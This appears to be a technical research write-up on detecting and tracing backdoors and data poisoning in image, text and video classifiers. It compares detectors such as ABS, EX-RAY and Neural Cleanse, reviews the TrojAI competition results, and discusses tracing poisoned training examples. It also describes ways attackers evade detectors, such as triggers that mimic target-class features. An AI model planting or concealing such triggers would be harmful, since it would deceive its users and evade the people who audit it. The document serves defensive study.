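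ABS alone therefore flagged 92.0% of poisoned models and 39.5% of clean ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. With EX-RAY, the rates were 71.7% and 3.4%, a ratio of about 21. Because there were only 19 false alarms, that ratio could plausibly be from about 14 to 32.

Suppose 1 model in 100 is poisoned and an investigator tests 10,000 models. ABS would flag about 92 of the 100 poisoned models but also about 3,910 of the 9,900 clean ones, so a flagged model would have only about a 2% chance of being poisoned. With EX-RAY, about 72 poisoned models and 341 clean ones would be flagged, which raises the chance to about 17%.

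If other evidence had already raised the probability of poisoning to 20%, a flag from ABS alone would raise it to 37%, and a flag from ABS with EX-RAY would raise it to 84%.

The first set gave the best result. The competition had several rounds, and its models contained either polygon triggers or filters that changed the whole image. The table gives the number of poisoned and clean models flagged in each set.

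| Round and trigger | Models: poisoned / clean | ABS alone | Likelihood ratio | With EX-RAY | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 276 / 552 | 254 / 218 | 2.3 | 198 / 19 | 21 |
| 2, filter | 276 / 552 | 260 / 293 | 1.8 | 204 / 32 | 13 |
| 3, polygon | 252 / 504 | 235 / 208 | 2.3 | 200 / 46 | 8.7 |
| 3, filter | 252 / 504 | 213 / 334 | 1.3 | 149 / 39 | 7.6 |
| 4, polygon | 143 / 504 | 137 / 355 | 1.4 | 105 / 53 | 7.0 |
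| 4, filter | 361 / 504 | 331 / 376 | 1.2 | 242 / 46 | 7.3 |

At a ratio of 7, a flag would raise the chance of poisoning from 1% to only about 7%. ABS raised more false alarms in round 4, when the researchers had two to five clean images, compared with 10 to 20 in the earlier rounds. A service with few trustworthy clips per class could have the same problem.

The researchers also chose the maximum trigger size for each round after looking at results on these same models, which may inflate the figures. But EX-RAY also improved on ABS alone on separate test models, where the researchers did not know which models were poisoned. In round 2, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one rose from 74% with ABS alone to 89% with EX-RAY.

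Neural Cleanse did much worse here than in its original six-model test. It flagged 180 models with polygon triggers and 332 of the 552 clean ones. The published table lists 252 poisoned models, but its accuracy figures are consistent only with 276. Using 276, the likelihood ratio was 1.1, so a flag barely raised the odds that a model was poisoned. Adding EX-RAY reduced the flagged models to 127 poisoned and 73 clean, which raised the ratio to 3.5.

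### Missed triggers and remaining false alarms

EX-RAY can only remove flags the first scanner raised, so it cannot recover a missed trigger and may discard a correct finding. In the first set, it discarded 56 of the 254 correct detections, which made negative results less informative. With ABS alone, the absence of a flag had a likelihood ratio of 0.13, which is fairly good evidence that the model was clean. With EX-RAY, the ratio was 0.29. An investigator could report both results, since a model that ABS never flagged is less suspicious than one that ABS flagged and EX-RAY cleared.

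In one missed backdoor, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes differed mainly in whether a sign had a red or a white border. The trigger's features overlapped with the real difference between the classes, so it could pass as natural. This kind of failure follows from Khaddaj and colleagues' argument about natural-looking triggers, and a saboteur could cause it on purpose by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

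The remaining false alarms can have the opposite cause. In one clean model, two classes looked so alike that almost any small disturbance could change the prediction from one to the other. The reconstructed trigger did not resemble the features that separate the classes, so EX-RAY classified it as planted.

The researchers also designed an attack against their own method, EX-RAY. During training, they forced the internal features of triggered images to resemble those of real target images. They then compared the resulting model with 20 clean ones. EX-RAY still detected the poisoned model, but at the strongest attack setting that left the model usable, the false alarm rate rose to 65%. Because the clean models had not changed, the researchers presumably had to loosen EX-RAY's settings to keep detecting the poisoned one. The attack requires control over the training process, and it reduced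 the model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers retrained five poisoned and five clean CIFAR-10 models to ignore their reconstructed triggers, then measured how large a trigger had to be to work afterwards. The average size rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. If natural responses are generally harder to remove, resistance to retraining would be evidence that a trigger wasn't planted, but five models of each kind are too few to establish a likelihood ratio.

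*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the method, puts more emphasis on triggers that are large or cover the whole picture. To find these, the first scanner must allow bigger changes, so it also picks up more natural triggers. When the EX-RAY researchers let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Stutter and blur affect whole frames, so a video scanner would face the same trade-off.

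### Later methods with fewer false alarms

EX-RAY filters triggers after the search, whereas Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) change the search itself in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They reason that the search can reach a planted target class through both its normal features and the trigger, but can reach other classes only through their normal features. If the search has to avoid a class's normal features, an ordinary class should become hard to reach, while the planted target should stay easy to reach.

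This works exactly in a simple linear classifier. Each ordinary class has a weight vector built from its own training examples. If the search is limited to directions at right angles to those examples, the highest possible score for that class is zero. The target class's weights also come partly from the triggered examples, so its highest score stays above zero. For a neural network, Yang and colleagues approximate this by penalising trial inputs whose internal features resemble those of ten clean examples of the class.

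They added this penalty to several existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse and MMBD, which looks for an input that the model assigns to one class by an unusually wide margin. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced MMBD's false alarm rate from 14% to 4%, but Neural Cleanse's rose slightly, from 28% to 30%. On a 40-class image set, the penalty reduced Neural Cleanse's false alarm rate from 90% to 72%, which is still high, so the penalty does not make every detector reliable.

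The penalty helped more with selective triggers, such as one that works only on fights. Yang and colleagues planted a small patch that affected a single CIFAR-10 class. MMBD found the backdoor and named the right target in 66% of runs without the penalty and 96% with it. They then made the attack more selective by adding the patch to some images from other classes and keeping the correct labels on those images. The rates fell to 40% without the penalty and 70% with it. The 70% rate still gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 17, but that ratio relies on a 4% false alarm rate from ten clean models tested five times each. The false alarms occurred in two of those 50 runs, which may both have involved the same model.

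Unlike EX-RAY in the red-polygon case, the improved MMBD also did well against a trigger made from the target class's own features. Yang and colleagues blended pieces of a dog's face into other pictures and labelled those pictures "dog". Detection stayed at 90% or more even when the pieces were strongly visible. They tested only one such trigger, so the result may not hold for other natural-looking triggers.

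Some newer scanners don't reconstruct a trigger. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) start with pictures that belong to none of the model's classes, alter them slightly and measure how much the model's confidence rises. They expect a larger rise in poisoned models and set the cut-off using a clean model. The method classified 90.7% of models correctly with access to some clean training images and 79.4% without any. If it was equally accurate on clean and poisoned models, those figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 10 and 4.

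### Applying the comparison to stutter

The service already has a candidate cue, so it could skip the reconstruction and use EX-RAY's comparison on the stutter itself. It would find one mask that separates clean fights from clean dances, and another that separates smooth fights from the same fights with stutter. For the second mask, it would use only clips whose label changes to "dancing".

If the masks overlap, stutter probably activates features that the model uses to recognise dancing, such as abrupt changes of pose, which would suggest a general weakness. If they don't overlap, the model has probably learned stutter as a separate sign of dancing. It could have learned this from relabelled fights or from buffering live streams, so the comparison would do little to show whether anyone planted the link.

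EX-RAY's result also depends on where the clean dance clips come from. If they come from the contractor's delivery and many stutter, stutter may become part of the measured difference between fights and dances. EX-RAY would then classify the response as natural, even if the employee had added the stutter. If the clips come from elsewhere and play smoothly, EX-RAY may classify an accidental link as planted. Yang and colleagues' penalty has the same weakness, because it also uses clean examples to determine a class's normal features.

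For video, the comparison should use a layer before the network averages its features over time, or the masks may not distinguish a freeze from smooth motion. The service would also need to measure its own error rates on video models, including clean ones trained on buffering dance clips.

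## How often cleanly trained models look poisoned

Nobody appears to have surveyed clean video classifiers for false signs of poisoning, so the best evidence comes from images and text. Published estimates range from about 1% of clean models to all of them, mainly because researchers counted different things. Some looked for any trigger-like pattern that an optimiser could find, while others counted the clean models that detectors mistook for poisoned ones. A model can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

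### A natural backdoor in all 56 models

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports the broadest search. It found 315 natural backdoors in 56 downloaded, normally trained models, with at least one in every model. Forty of the models classify images, 14 classify text and two analyse program code.

Their definition covers planted and natural backdoors alike. A model f has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and there is a transformation g that sends most inputs to one wrong class without changing what a person would recognise in them. Nobody can compute what a person would recognise in every picture, so the researchers replace that condition with a limit on the size of the change:

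Φ( h(g(x)), h(x) ) ≤ β.

Here h converts the picture x into the form in which the researchers measure the change, such as pixels or a network's internal features. Φ is a distance, and β is the largest distance they allow. In practice, they counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than planted triggers of the same type.

By this definition, the video service's classifier has a backdoor vulnerability whether or not anyone tampered with it.

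The search works much like the trigger reconstruction in Neural Cleanse, but it allows more kinds of change. For a local change, the optimiser adjusts a mask and a pattern, and both may vary from picture to picture. For a change to the whole picture, it adjusts a small network layer that alters the picture's internal features before software turns them back into pixels. In both cases it minimises

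ℓ(f(g(x)), y) + λ · k · [ Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β ]ᵇ,

where ℓ, y and λ mean the same as in Neural Cleanse, k is another weight, and b is greater than 1. The second term rises steeply as the change nears the limit.

The table gives results for 20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would pick the target class 10% of the time. The researchers tried five or six target classes per model, and the figures are the highest attack success rates (ASRs) they found.

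| Natural trigger | Average ASR | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the picture replaced with another class | 99.95% | 99.9% to 100% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 95.5% | 73% to 99.6% |
| Patch | 88.3% | 76% to 96% |
| Blended pattern | 86.4% | 61% to 99.9% |
| Stripes | 68.7% | 39% to 86% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 30% to 94% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% | 19% to 46% |

The top row hardly counts as a vulnerability. If half of a cat picture shows an aeroplane, "aeroplane" is a reasonable label, and a person probably wouldn't see only a cat either. The patches are more troubling, because in 17 of the 20 models the best patch had an ASR above 80%. If the same search found such a patch in a suspect model, the likelihood ratio for poisoning would be at most 20/17, or about 1.2, even if every poisoned model had one.

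The total of 315 also depends on how many kinds of change the search allows. On the same image models, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53 and a third scanner found 65, all of them patches.

Text models were no safer. In most cases, adding ten or fewer words changed more than 80% of the labels, and in one film-review classifier, adding just the word "tomatoes" could flip 90%.

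### Evidence that the data set is the main cause

The researchers attribute natural backdoors mainly to what the training data contains. To test this, they built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs, then tried them on five other networks trained on the same data. Most of the triggers still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70%. One trigger that altered features across the whole image was less effective, but it still changed the predicted class of about half the test images on three of the networks.

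Triggers built on two networks from the same architecture family usually worked better on other networks in that family than on networks outside it. The researchers also retrained one network repeatedly, changing one training setting each time. Smaller batches, meaning fewer pictures per training step, lowered the attack success rate by around 20 points. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, had little effect.

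These results support the researchers' conclusion but do not prove it. The experiments kept the data set fixed, and a more direct test would be to train one design on several data sets and check whether the triggers change. Building a trigger on three networks at once also favours patterns that transfer between networks. The experiments do show that separately trained networks can share a trigger-like response when they learn from the same data.

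### Hidden models in the TrojAI competition

TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, measured false alarms directly. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020. In each round, teams developed detectors using models labelled clean or poisoned. They then submitted the detectors to the US standards institute NIST, which ran them without internet access on models the teams had never seen. Each detector returned the probability that a given model was poisoned.

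Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector for a round and looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had judged more likely poisoned than clean.

| Round | Type of model | Clean test models | Misjudged by at least half of the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 50 | 7 (14%) |
| 2 | Image classification | 72 | 2 (3%) |
| 3 | Image classification | 144 | 11 (8%) |
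| 4 | Image classification | 144 | 6 (4%) |
| 5 | Text | 252 | 36 (14%) |
| 6 | Text | 240 | 16 (7%) |
| 7 | Text | 192 | 8 (4%) |
| 8 | Text | 180 | 7 (4%) |
| 9 | Text | 216 | 22 (10%) |
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| 11 | Image classification | 108 | 1 (1%) |
| 12 | PDF security | 60 | 2 (3%) |

Over the 12 rounds, this adds up to 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7.3%. A typical detector's false alarm rate could be much higher. If five teams each flagged 20% of clean models and made their mistakes independently, at least three of them would misjudge the same model about 6% of the time. A share of a few per cent therefore does not show that the misjudged models had anything unusual in common. Reese and colleagues call them only "candidates" for natural vulnerabilities and say that confirming any would take further analysis.

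### The link with adversarial training

To find out what the misjudged models had in common, Reese and colleagues compared the models' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out. Adversarial training uses inputs altered to fool the model, and its strength is the largest alteration allowed. The misjudged models tended to have the highest strength.

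This is weak evidence because that round had only six misjudged models. Each setting had a 5% chance of standing out by accident, so on average one in 20 unrelated settings would do so. But adversarial training also stood out in round 5, among 36 misjudged text models. Half of those 36 were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 data sets in use. Reese and colleagues suggest that this collection may cause natural vulnerabilities or may differ enough from the others to cause detector errors. The trends did not appear in every round, and the teams correctly judged many models with the same settings.

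The link is surprising because, according to *EX-RAY*, the organisers introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. With the same limit on trigger size, ABS flagged fewer clean models in round 3 than in round 2. But the share of clean models that at least half the teams misjudged rose from 3% to 8%.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* may help explain this. It still found patches with an attack success rate above 70% in ImageNet models with weak adversarial training. At the highest training strength, an effective patch had to be larger than the study's size limit, but clean accuracy was only 56%, compared with 76% for a normal model. If strong adversarial training makes natural patches harder to find, such patches are unlikely to be why detectors flagged the clean models with the strongest adversarial training. More likely, the training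 changed something else that the detectors measure.

### The patch experiment

Reese and colleagues also tested directly whether clean models respond to patches as poisoned ones do. They used the 216 test models from round 11, half of them clean, which classified 256-by-256-pixel pictures of traffic signs pasted onto background scenes. For each model, they optimised six kinds of patch to make it misclassify the pictures and put them in the same wrong class.

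| Position | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right corner of the background | 48 pixels wide | 32 pixels wide | 16 pixels wide |
| On the sign | 50% to 75% of its area | 35% to 50% | 5% to 15% |

The small patches on the sign matched the polygon triggers planted in some of the poisoned models. Because an optimiser can get stuck on a poor solution, the researchers ran each attack from five random starting points, each with a random true class. They recorded the median and highest attack success rates.

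Large background patches had consistently high attack success rates (ASRs), probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches usually had median ASRs below 20%, although a few were much higher. Small patches on the sign were more effective on average. For all six kinds of patch, ASRs were broadly similar in clean and poisoned models, though slightly lower on average in the poisoned ones. The main difference was a group of unusually strong small and medium patches on the sign, which appeared only in poisoned models.

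Many of the strong small patches were rediscovered triggers. For true classes that a planted trigger affected, 73% of the patches made the model classify pictures as the planted target class. For other true classes, 18% made it classify them as a class that some planted trigger used as its target. Most of the rediscovered patches also looked like the original triggers.

Reese and colleagues then removed every patch that shared a true class or a target class with a planted trigger. The remaining patches had similar ASRs in clean and poisoned models. This exclusion also removes patches that matched a planted trigger's class by coincidence.

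They conclude that trigger-like patches had an ASR of at most 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time. But their sentence, as printed, applies the 80% limit to small patches that do share a class with a planted trigger. This conflicts with their own account of singling out patches above 80% and finding rediscovered triggers among them. They probably mean that no small patch on a sign exceeded 80% after they removed the overlapping ones. Even that reading works only if the 18% figure describes all the small patches. If it describes just those above 80%, most of the strong patches in that group would have survived the exclusion.

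The 80% figure applies to small patches on traffic signs, in models that had some adversarial training, after five attempts per model, so it is not a general dividing line between natural and planted triggers. Natural patches exceeded 80% in most of the CIFAR-10 models. Planted triggers reached almost 100% because the organisers chose to build reliable ones, and some of the planted responses in video experiments were well below 80%.

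### Why the published figures disagree

Sources disagree most about round 2. *EX-RAY* states that up to 40% of its 552 clean training models have natural backdoors that are hard to distinguish from planted ones. In the count by Reese and colleagues, at least half of the teams misjudged only 2 of the 72 clean test models.

The 40% matches the share of clean models that one scanner, ABS, flagged with a generous limit on trigger size. *EX-RAY* chose that limit so that ABS would miss few planted triggers and leave many false alarms for *EX-RAY*'s own filter to remove. In experiments with larger planted triggers, *EX-RAY* raised the limit further, and ABS flagged nearly every clean model.

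| Clean models | Largest trigger allowed | Flagged by ABS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 pixels, a quarter of the picture | 17 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 600 pixels, more than half of the picture | 20 of 20 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 pixels, about 8% of the picture | 16 of 17 |

The count of 2 in 72 comes from each team's best detector, after the team had tuned it on labelled models and often filtered out false alarms. It includes only models that at least half of the teams misjudged. *EX-RAY*'s filter cut the share of clean training models flagged from 40% to 3.4%, which is close to 2 in 72 (2.8%). The agreement is rough, because with so few test models the true share could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 10%. A filter doesn't remove a model's trigger-like response, so many of those 552 models could have had natural backdoors even though good detectors judged them clean.

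Reese and colleagues also seem inconsistent about how much natural trojans differ from planted ones. In their summary, they say that natural trojans can be exploited just like planted ones, "blurring the line" between a flawed model and an attacked one. But in the patch study, they call planted triggers "effectively a different class of attack" and see no sign that natural vulnerabilities interfered with the competition's results.

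The summary's definition is broad and includes any exploitable shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. The patch study tests whether a small patch can work as reliably as a planted polygon. A classifier that mistakes every animal on grass for a cow would look poisoned under the summary's definition, but it might resist every small patch.

The patch study was also a poor test of interference. Only one clean model in Round 11 was misjudged by at least half of the teams, so there was almost nothing to compare with the patch results. In their final chapter, Reese and colleagues write that learned correlations in clean models often led to false alarms, and they list finding reliable ways to tell such weaknesses from planted trojans as a subject for future research.

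### False alarms caused by training settings

A detector can also flag a clean model because its training differed from that of the reference models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found an example in fine-tuned language models, which are existing models that a developer has trained further on a new task.

Khilar's detector uses only the model's weights. It measures how strongly the changes from fine-tuning act on each vocabulary item, then compares the results with the normal range for clean fine-tuned models. The most extreme value is the model's score, and the detector flags the model if that score is higher than the score of every held-out clean model.

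Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the detector flagged both. Khilar had previously measured false alarms only on models trained with the same settings as the reference models. A lower learning rate generally changes the weights less, and this difference probably raised the two models' scores.

Khilar then rescaled each model's changes to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. This reduced the number of clean models flagged from two out of six to none, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. The score of one model trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times. With only six clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 39%.

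The reference models didn't have to share the suspect model's task, but differences in the learning rate mattered. An investigator could easily match the subject matter and overlook the training settings. Reese and colleagues also found that many TrojAI detectors were extremely sensitive to learning rates and the length of training.

The learning rate had little effect on natural triggers in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but it was enough to push two clean language models over a detector's threshold. The two results come from different kinds of model and test, but they show how a false alarm can occur without a real weakness in the model.

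### Applying the surveys to video

Neither the 56 downloaded models nor the TrojAI collection includes a video classifier. The percentages therefore don't apply to video classifiers, but some of the reasons behind them probably do.

A search for natural triggers should succeed at least as easily on video as on images, because a clip has many more values to adjust than a picture. This matters if the service reconstructs a trigger from its model. It matters less for stutter, which a moderator noticed in ordinary uploads. Unlike a patch, a two-frame freeze also leaves an optimiser almost nothing to adjust. The low ASR for warping shows that clean models don't respond strongly to every type of change, even after a search. Clean video models therefore probably send stuttering clips to one wrong class at a rate well below the 88% average for optimised patches.

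The false alarm rate also depends on the quality of the clean models. TrojAI's organisers aimed for high accuracy and resistance to small alterations because ordinary mistakes can look like triggers. They set aside some models that fell short of their accuracy standard. Video classifiers are often less accurate. The clean I3D network in the glitch experiments got only about 70% of HMDB-51 clips right. A detector with few false alarms on TrojAI's models could have many more on such a network.

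When the service trains clean reference models for its rank test, it should vary the learning rate, the length of training and the strength of any adversarial training. If none of 60 such models came close to the suspect's 80%, the service could be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of clean models trained in those ways would do so. With ten models, that upper limit would be about 26%.

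## Tracing the errors back to the training data

A company that has its training set can search it for the clips that taught the model its response. The video service already suspects stutter, so it can start by retraining the model without the stuttering clips.

### Removing clips and retraining

Suppose 300 of the training clips labelled "dancing" stutter. The service trains five models on the full set, five without those 300 clips, and five without 300 smooth dance clips chosen at random. It needs several models of each kind because the starting weights and the order of the clips vary from run to run. If adding stutter to other clips makes the first group label about 80% of them "dancing", the second 4% and the third 79%, the models learned the response from the stuttering clips. The third group rules out the possibility that removing any 300 dance clips would have had the same effect.

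This evidence doesn't show that anyone planted the response. Removing the 300 clips would break the link between stutter and "dancing" just as thoroughly if they were real dances from the live-stream archive. The errors would disappear whether or not the clips were planted, so their disappearance has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Removing only part of the batch can be more informative. Suppose 100 of the 300 clips show fights with the wrong label and 200 show real dances. If the attack success rate drops to 10% without the fights but stays at 75% without the dances, the wrong labels caused most of the errors. The live-stream archive is then a poor explanation, though a careless labeller is still a possible one. But if the model can learn the response from either subset alone, removing one at a time will change little.

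If a response survives the removal of some suspect clips, those clips may still have contributed to it. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Goel and colleagues in which removing a random half of the poisoned images failed to eliminate a patch trigger, while removing all of them succeeded. In a more extreme case from the paper's own tests, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 used 500 training images with faint noise. Removing the 19% of poisoned images that the paper's method had found, along with some clean images it had flagged by mistake, ended the attack. Removing the other 81% instead left it fully effective.

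Retraining is slow, so researchers have developed quicker ways to make a finished model forget examples. *Delta-Influence* found that one of these methods removed attacks about as well as full retraining and that another failed. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two deletion methods on accidental-looking patterns, and neither removed the learned link, even when given every example with the pattern. If the model still responds to stutter after a quick method is applied, the service should retrain from scratch before drawing a conclusion.

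### Feature strength

Without a candidate cue, an investigator has to find the suspicious examples before removing them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can do this without assumptions, and they propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong if each additional example that has it changes the model's predictions a lot.

To measure this, they train many models on random subsets of the data. For an example z and a subset S′, the margin f(z; S′) is the score that the model gives z's label minus its highest score for any other label. A poisoned example keeps the label that the attacker gave it. Let g(k) be the average margin of examples with the feature, in models whose subsets contained exactly k examples with the feature but not z itself. The strength of the feature is

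s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If stuttering clips labelled "dancing" have an average margin of −2.0 in models trained on 20 other such clips, and −1.9 in models trained on 21, the strength of stutter at k = 20 is 0.1.

The assumption compares the trigger with every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples, p. If each subset contains a share α of the training set, the trigger's strength at k = αp must exceed that of every other feature by at least some margin δ. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by the attack's success. A model trained without poisoned examples should do badly on them, and a model trained on all of them should do well, so the average margin must rise steeply somewhere in between. The argument doesn't guarantee that the steep rise occurs at αp, which matters in one of their experiments.

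A natural feature could also be stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to remove the planted one first. That is a good answer for someone who wants a safe model, but for someone investigating sabotage, it means the method could single out the live-stream archive just as it could the relabelled fights.

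### Searching for examples that support one another

Nobody can list every feature in a data set and measure its strength. Khaddaj and colleagues instead fit a linear formula for each example z that predicts its margin from the training examples in the subset. The formula gives each training example i a weight w(z, i), roughly the amount by which including i raises the margin of z. If Φ is the set of examples with a feature, the feature's strength is approximately

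the average, over all z in Φ, of [mean w(z, i) for i in Φ − mean w(z, i) for i outside Φ].

The members of a strong group therefore raise one another's margins more than other examples do. The search starts with a random group and repeatedly swaps one member for one outsider, each time choosing the swap that most increases this mutual support, until no swap helps. The researchers used ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120, and 1,000 random starts for each. Examples that often ended up in the final groups received high scores. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring 10%, or 20% in the second setting below, and retrained.

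They tested the method in eight settings on CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models for each. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Setting | Labels of poisoned images | Share poisoned | AUROC of strength estimate | AUROC of search score | Accuracy on triggered images, before → after |
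|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.94 | 19.9% → 85.1% |
| 2 | Wrong | 5% | 0.609 (0.993 with smaller subsets) | 0.92 | 12.9% → 83.1% |
| 3 | Wrong | 1.5% | 0.980 | 0.74 | 49.6% → 84.1% |
| 4 | Wrong | 5% | 0.977 | 0.80 | 10.7% → 83.7% |
| 5 | Correct | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.93 | 75.6% → 83.7% |
| 6 | Correct | 5% | 0.999 | 0.93 | 41.9% → 84.8% |
| 7 | Correct | 5% | 0.970 | 0.91 | 71.7% → 84.0% |
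| 8 | Correct | 10% | 0.983 | 0.96 | 52.1% → 84.7% |

The method restored accuracy on triggered images in all eight settings, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The AUROC column for the strength estimate tests the researchers' assumption, because they calculated that estimate using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. An investigator would have only the search score, which was noticeably worse in settings 3 and 4.

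In the second setting, each subset initially held half of the training data, including about 1,250 poisoned images. The models had already learned the trigger from these, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Reducing the subsets to 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned images, solved the problem. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. An investigator who didn't know this would have to try several subset sizes and train a new collection of models for each.

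The list of removed images is also poor evidence against any particular supplier. In the first setting, the top 10% contained 5,000 images, but only 750 images in the whole training set were poisoned, so at least 85% of the removed images were not. All eight data sets were poisoned, and the procedure would remove 10% of an unpoisoned one too, so the experiments do not give a false alarm rate for deciding whether poisoning occurred.

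### Cheaper ways to find influential clips

The small image models took about 40 seconds each to train, so 16 graphics processors, each training three models at once, finished 100,000 of them in about a day. If the service's video classifier took ten hours to train on one processor, training 100,000 of them would take 16 processors about seven years. The service has a candidate cue, stutter, so it can measure that cue's strength directly. Training five models at each of six doses, from none of the 300 stuttering clips to all of them, would take only 30 runs.

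Newer methods can search the whole training set with a similar amount of computation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates how a prediction would change if each training example counted slightly more or less. The software works backwards through the training run and adds up each example's effect at every step. For one CIFAR-10 test image, this took 15 minutes on one processor, three to five times as long as training the model. When Ilyas and Engstrom retrained the model without random 1% subsets of the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods.

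The calculation requires the investigator to repeat the original training run exactly, including the order of the data. It also works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects on the result, which is not true of many standard training procedures. Each prediction needs its own backward pass, so a large error cluster would take a lot of compute.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that one backward pass can handle a weighted combination of predictions. The service could average the "dancing" scores of 50 stuttering clips and find every training clip's effect on that average with the compute of three to five training runs. Accurate estimates for each stuttering clip separately would take more compute. For 500 test images and 1% of the data removed, 100 backward passes gave an average correlation of 0.45, compared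 with 0.91 for one pass per image.

Planted triggers may be difficult for these methods to trace. These methods measure the effect of small changes to the full training set, and in the second setting of Khaddaj and colleagues, adding or removing one poisoned image made no difference. Both papers tested removing random examples, but the case that matters to the service is removing a whole group of similar clips. The service should therefore treat the highest-ranked clips as suggestions and check them by retraining without them.

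Published work on attribution for data that involves motion covers models other than classifiers. *GUILD* (2026) used MAGIC to judge which demonstrations to collect when training a policy to imitate them, and *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) is about models that generate video. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) warns that attribution for video generators gives too much weight to static appearance and too little to motion. If classifiers have the same problem, searching the training data for clips similar to a stuttering nightclub clip might return other nightclub clips and miss other stuttering clips.

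### From one error to the responsible examples

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from a single wrong prediction and look for the group of training examples behind it. They search for groups because a single poisoned example usually contributes very little. Their method has five steps:

1. For each training example, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would shift if the model began to forget it. Forgetting means giving every class the same probability.
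2. Divide the examples into two groups according to these shifts.
3. Adjust a copy of the model so that it forgets one group but still classifies the rest correctly.
4. Run the misclassified input through the copy. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model, set the forgotten group aside as innocent.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until no group passes this test.

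In symbols, a group is innocent if

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y),

where x is the misclassified input, y the wrong label, F the original model and F⁻ the copy. The loss ℓ is low when a model is confident in y. In one test with a patch trigger, the average loss was 0.09 for the original model, 0.02 after it forgot an innocent group and 6.91 after it forgot the poisoned one.

Shan and colleagues tried nine combinations of attack and data set, eight with images and one with malware, and traced 1,000 errors in each. Between 98.4% and 99.8% of the examples they flagged were poisoned, and they found between 96.8% and 99.9% of all the poisoned examples. At these rates, the method flagged about 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned images and 25 clean ones for the patch on CIFAR-10. It did almost as well when the trigger was a real pair of glasses in photographs of faces. Each trace took between 2 minutes and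 3.5 hours.

Attackers who knew about the method could do little against it. In one test, adding 10,000 decoy images lowered the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also cut the attack success rate to 21%.

*Delta-Influence* traces errors differently and flags many more clean images. It changes a misclassified image's label at random, blurs or rotates the image, and looks for training examples whose influence drops each time. With a patch trigger in 1% of CIFAR-10, the method found 99% of the poisoned images but also flagged about 2,300 of the 49,500 clean ones. Across six tests, only 2% to 37% of the flagged images were poisoned. Retraining without the flagged images still cut the attack success rate below 5% every time. The lists are therefore good enough for repairing a model, but they include too many clean images to support an accusation against a supplier.

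### Ordinary errors and honest batches

Shan and colleagues also used their method to tell poisoning from other causes of error. They reason that an ordinary mistake depends on much of the training data, so forgetting either of the first two groups should disturb it. If neither group passes the test for innocence, the method reports that the error did not come from poisoning. It raised no false alarms on 100 randomly chosen ordinary errors from each of five data sets, or on inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model.

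With 500 ordinary errors, an upper limit on the false alarm rate would be about 0.6% if the errors were independent, but errors from only five data sets are unlikely to be independent. The larger problem for the service is that a response learned from the live-stream archive comes from a particular group of training examples, while most random errors do not. Forgetting the archive would probably remove the error, and forgetting unrelated clips would leave it in place, as with poisoned data. Nobody appears to have measured how often the method flags such batches, so its result cannot be strong evidence of sabotage.

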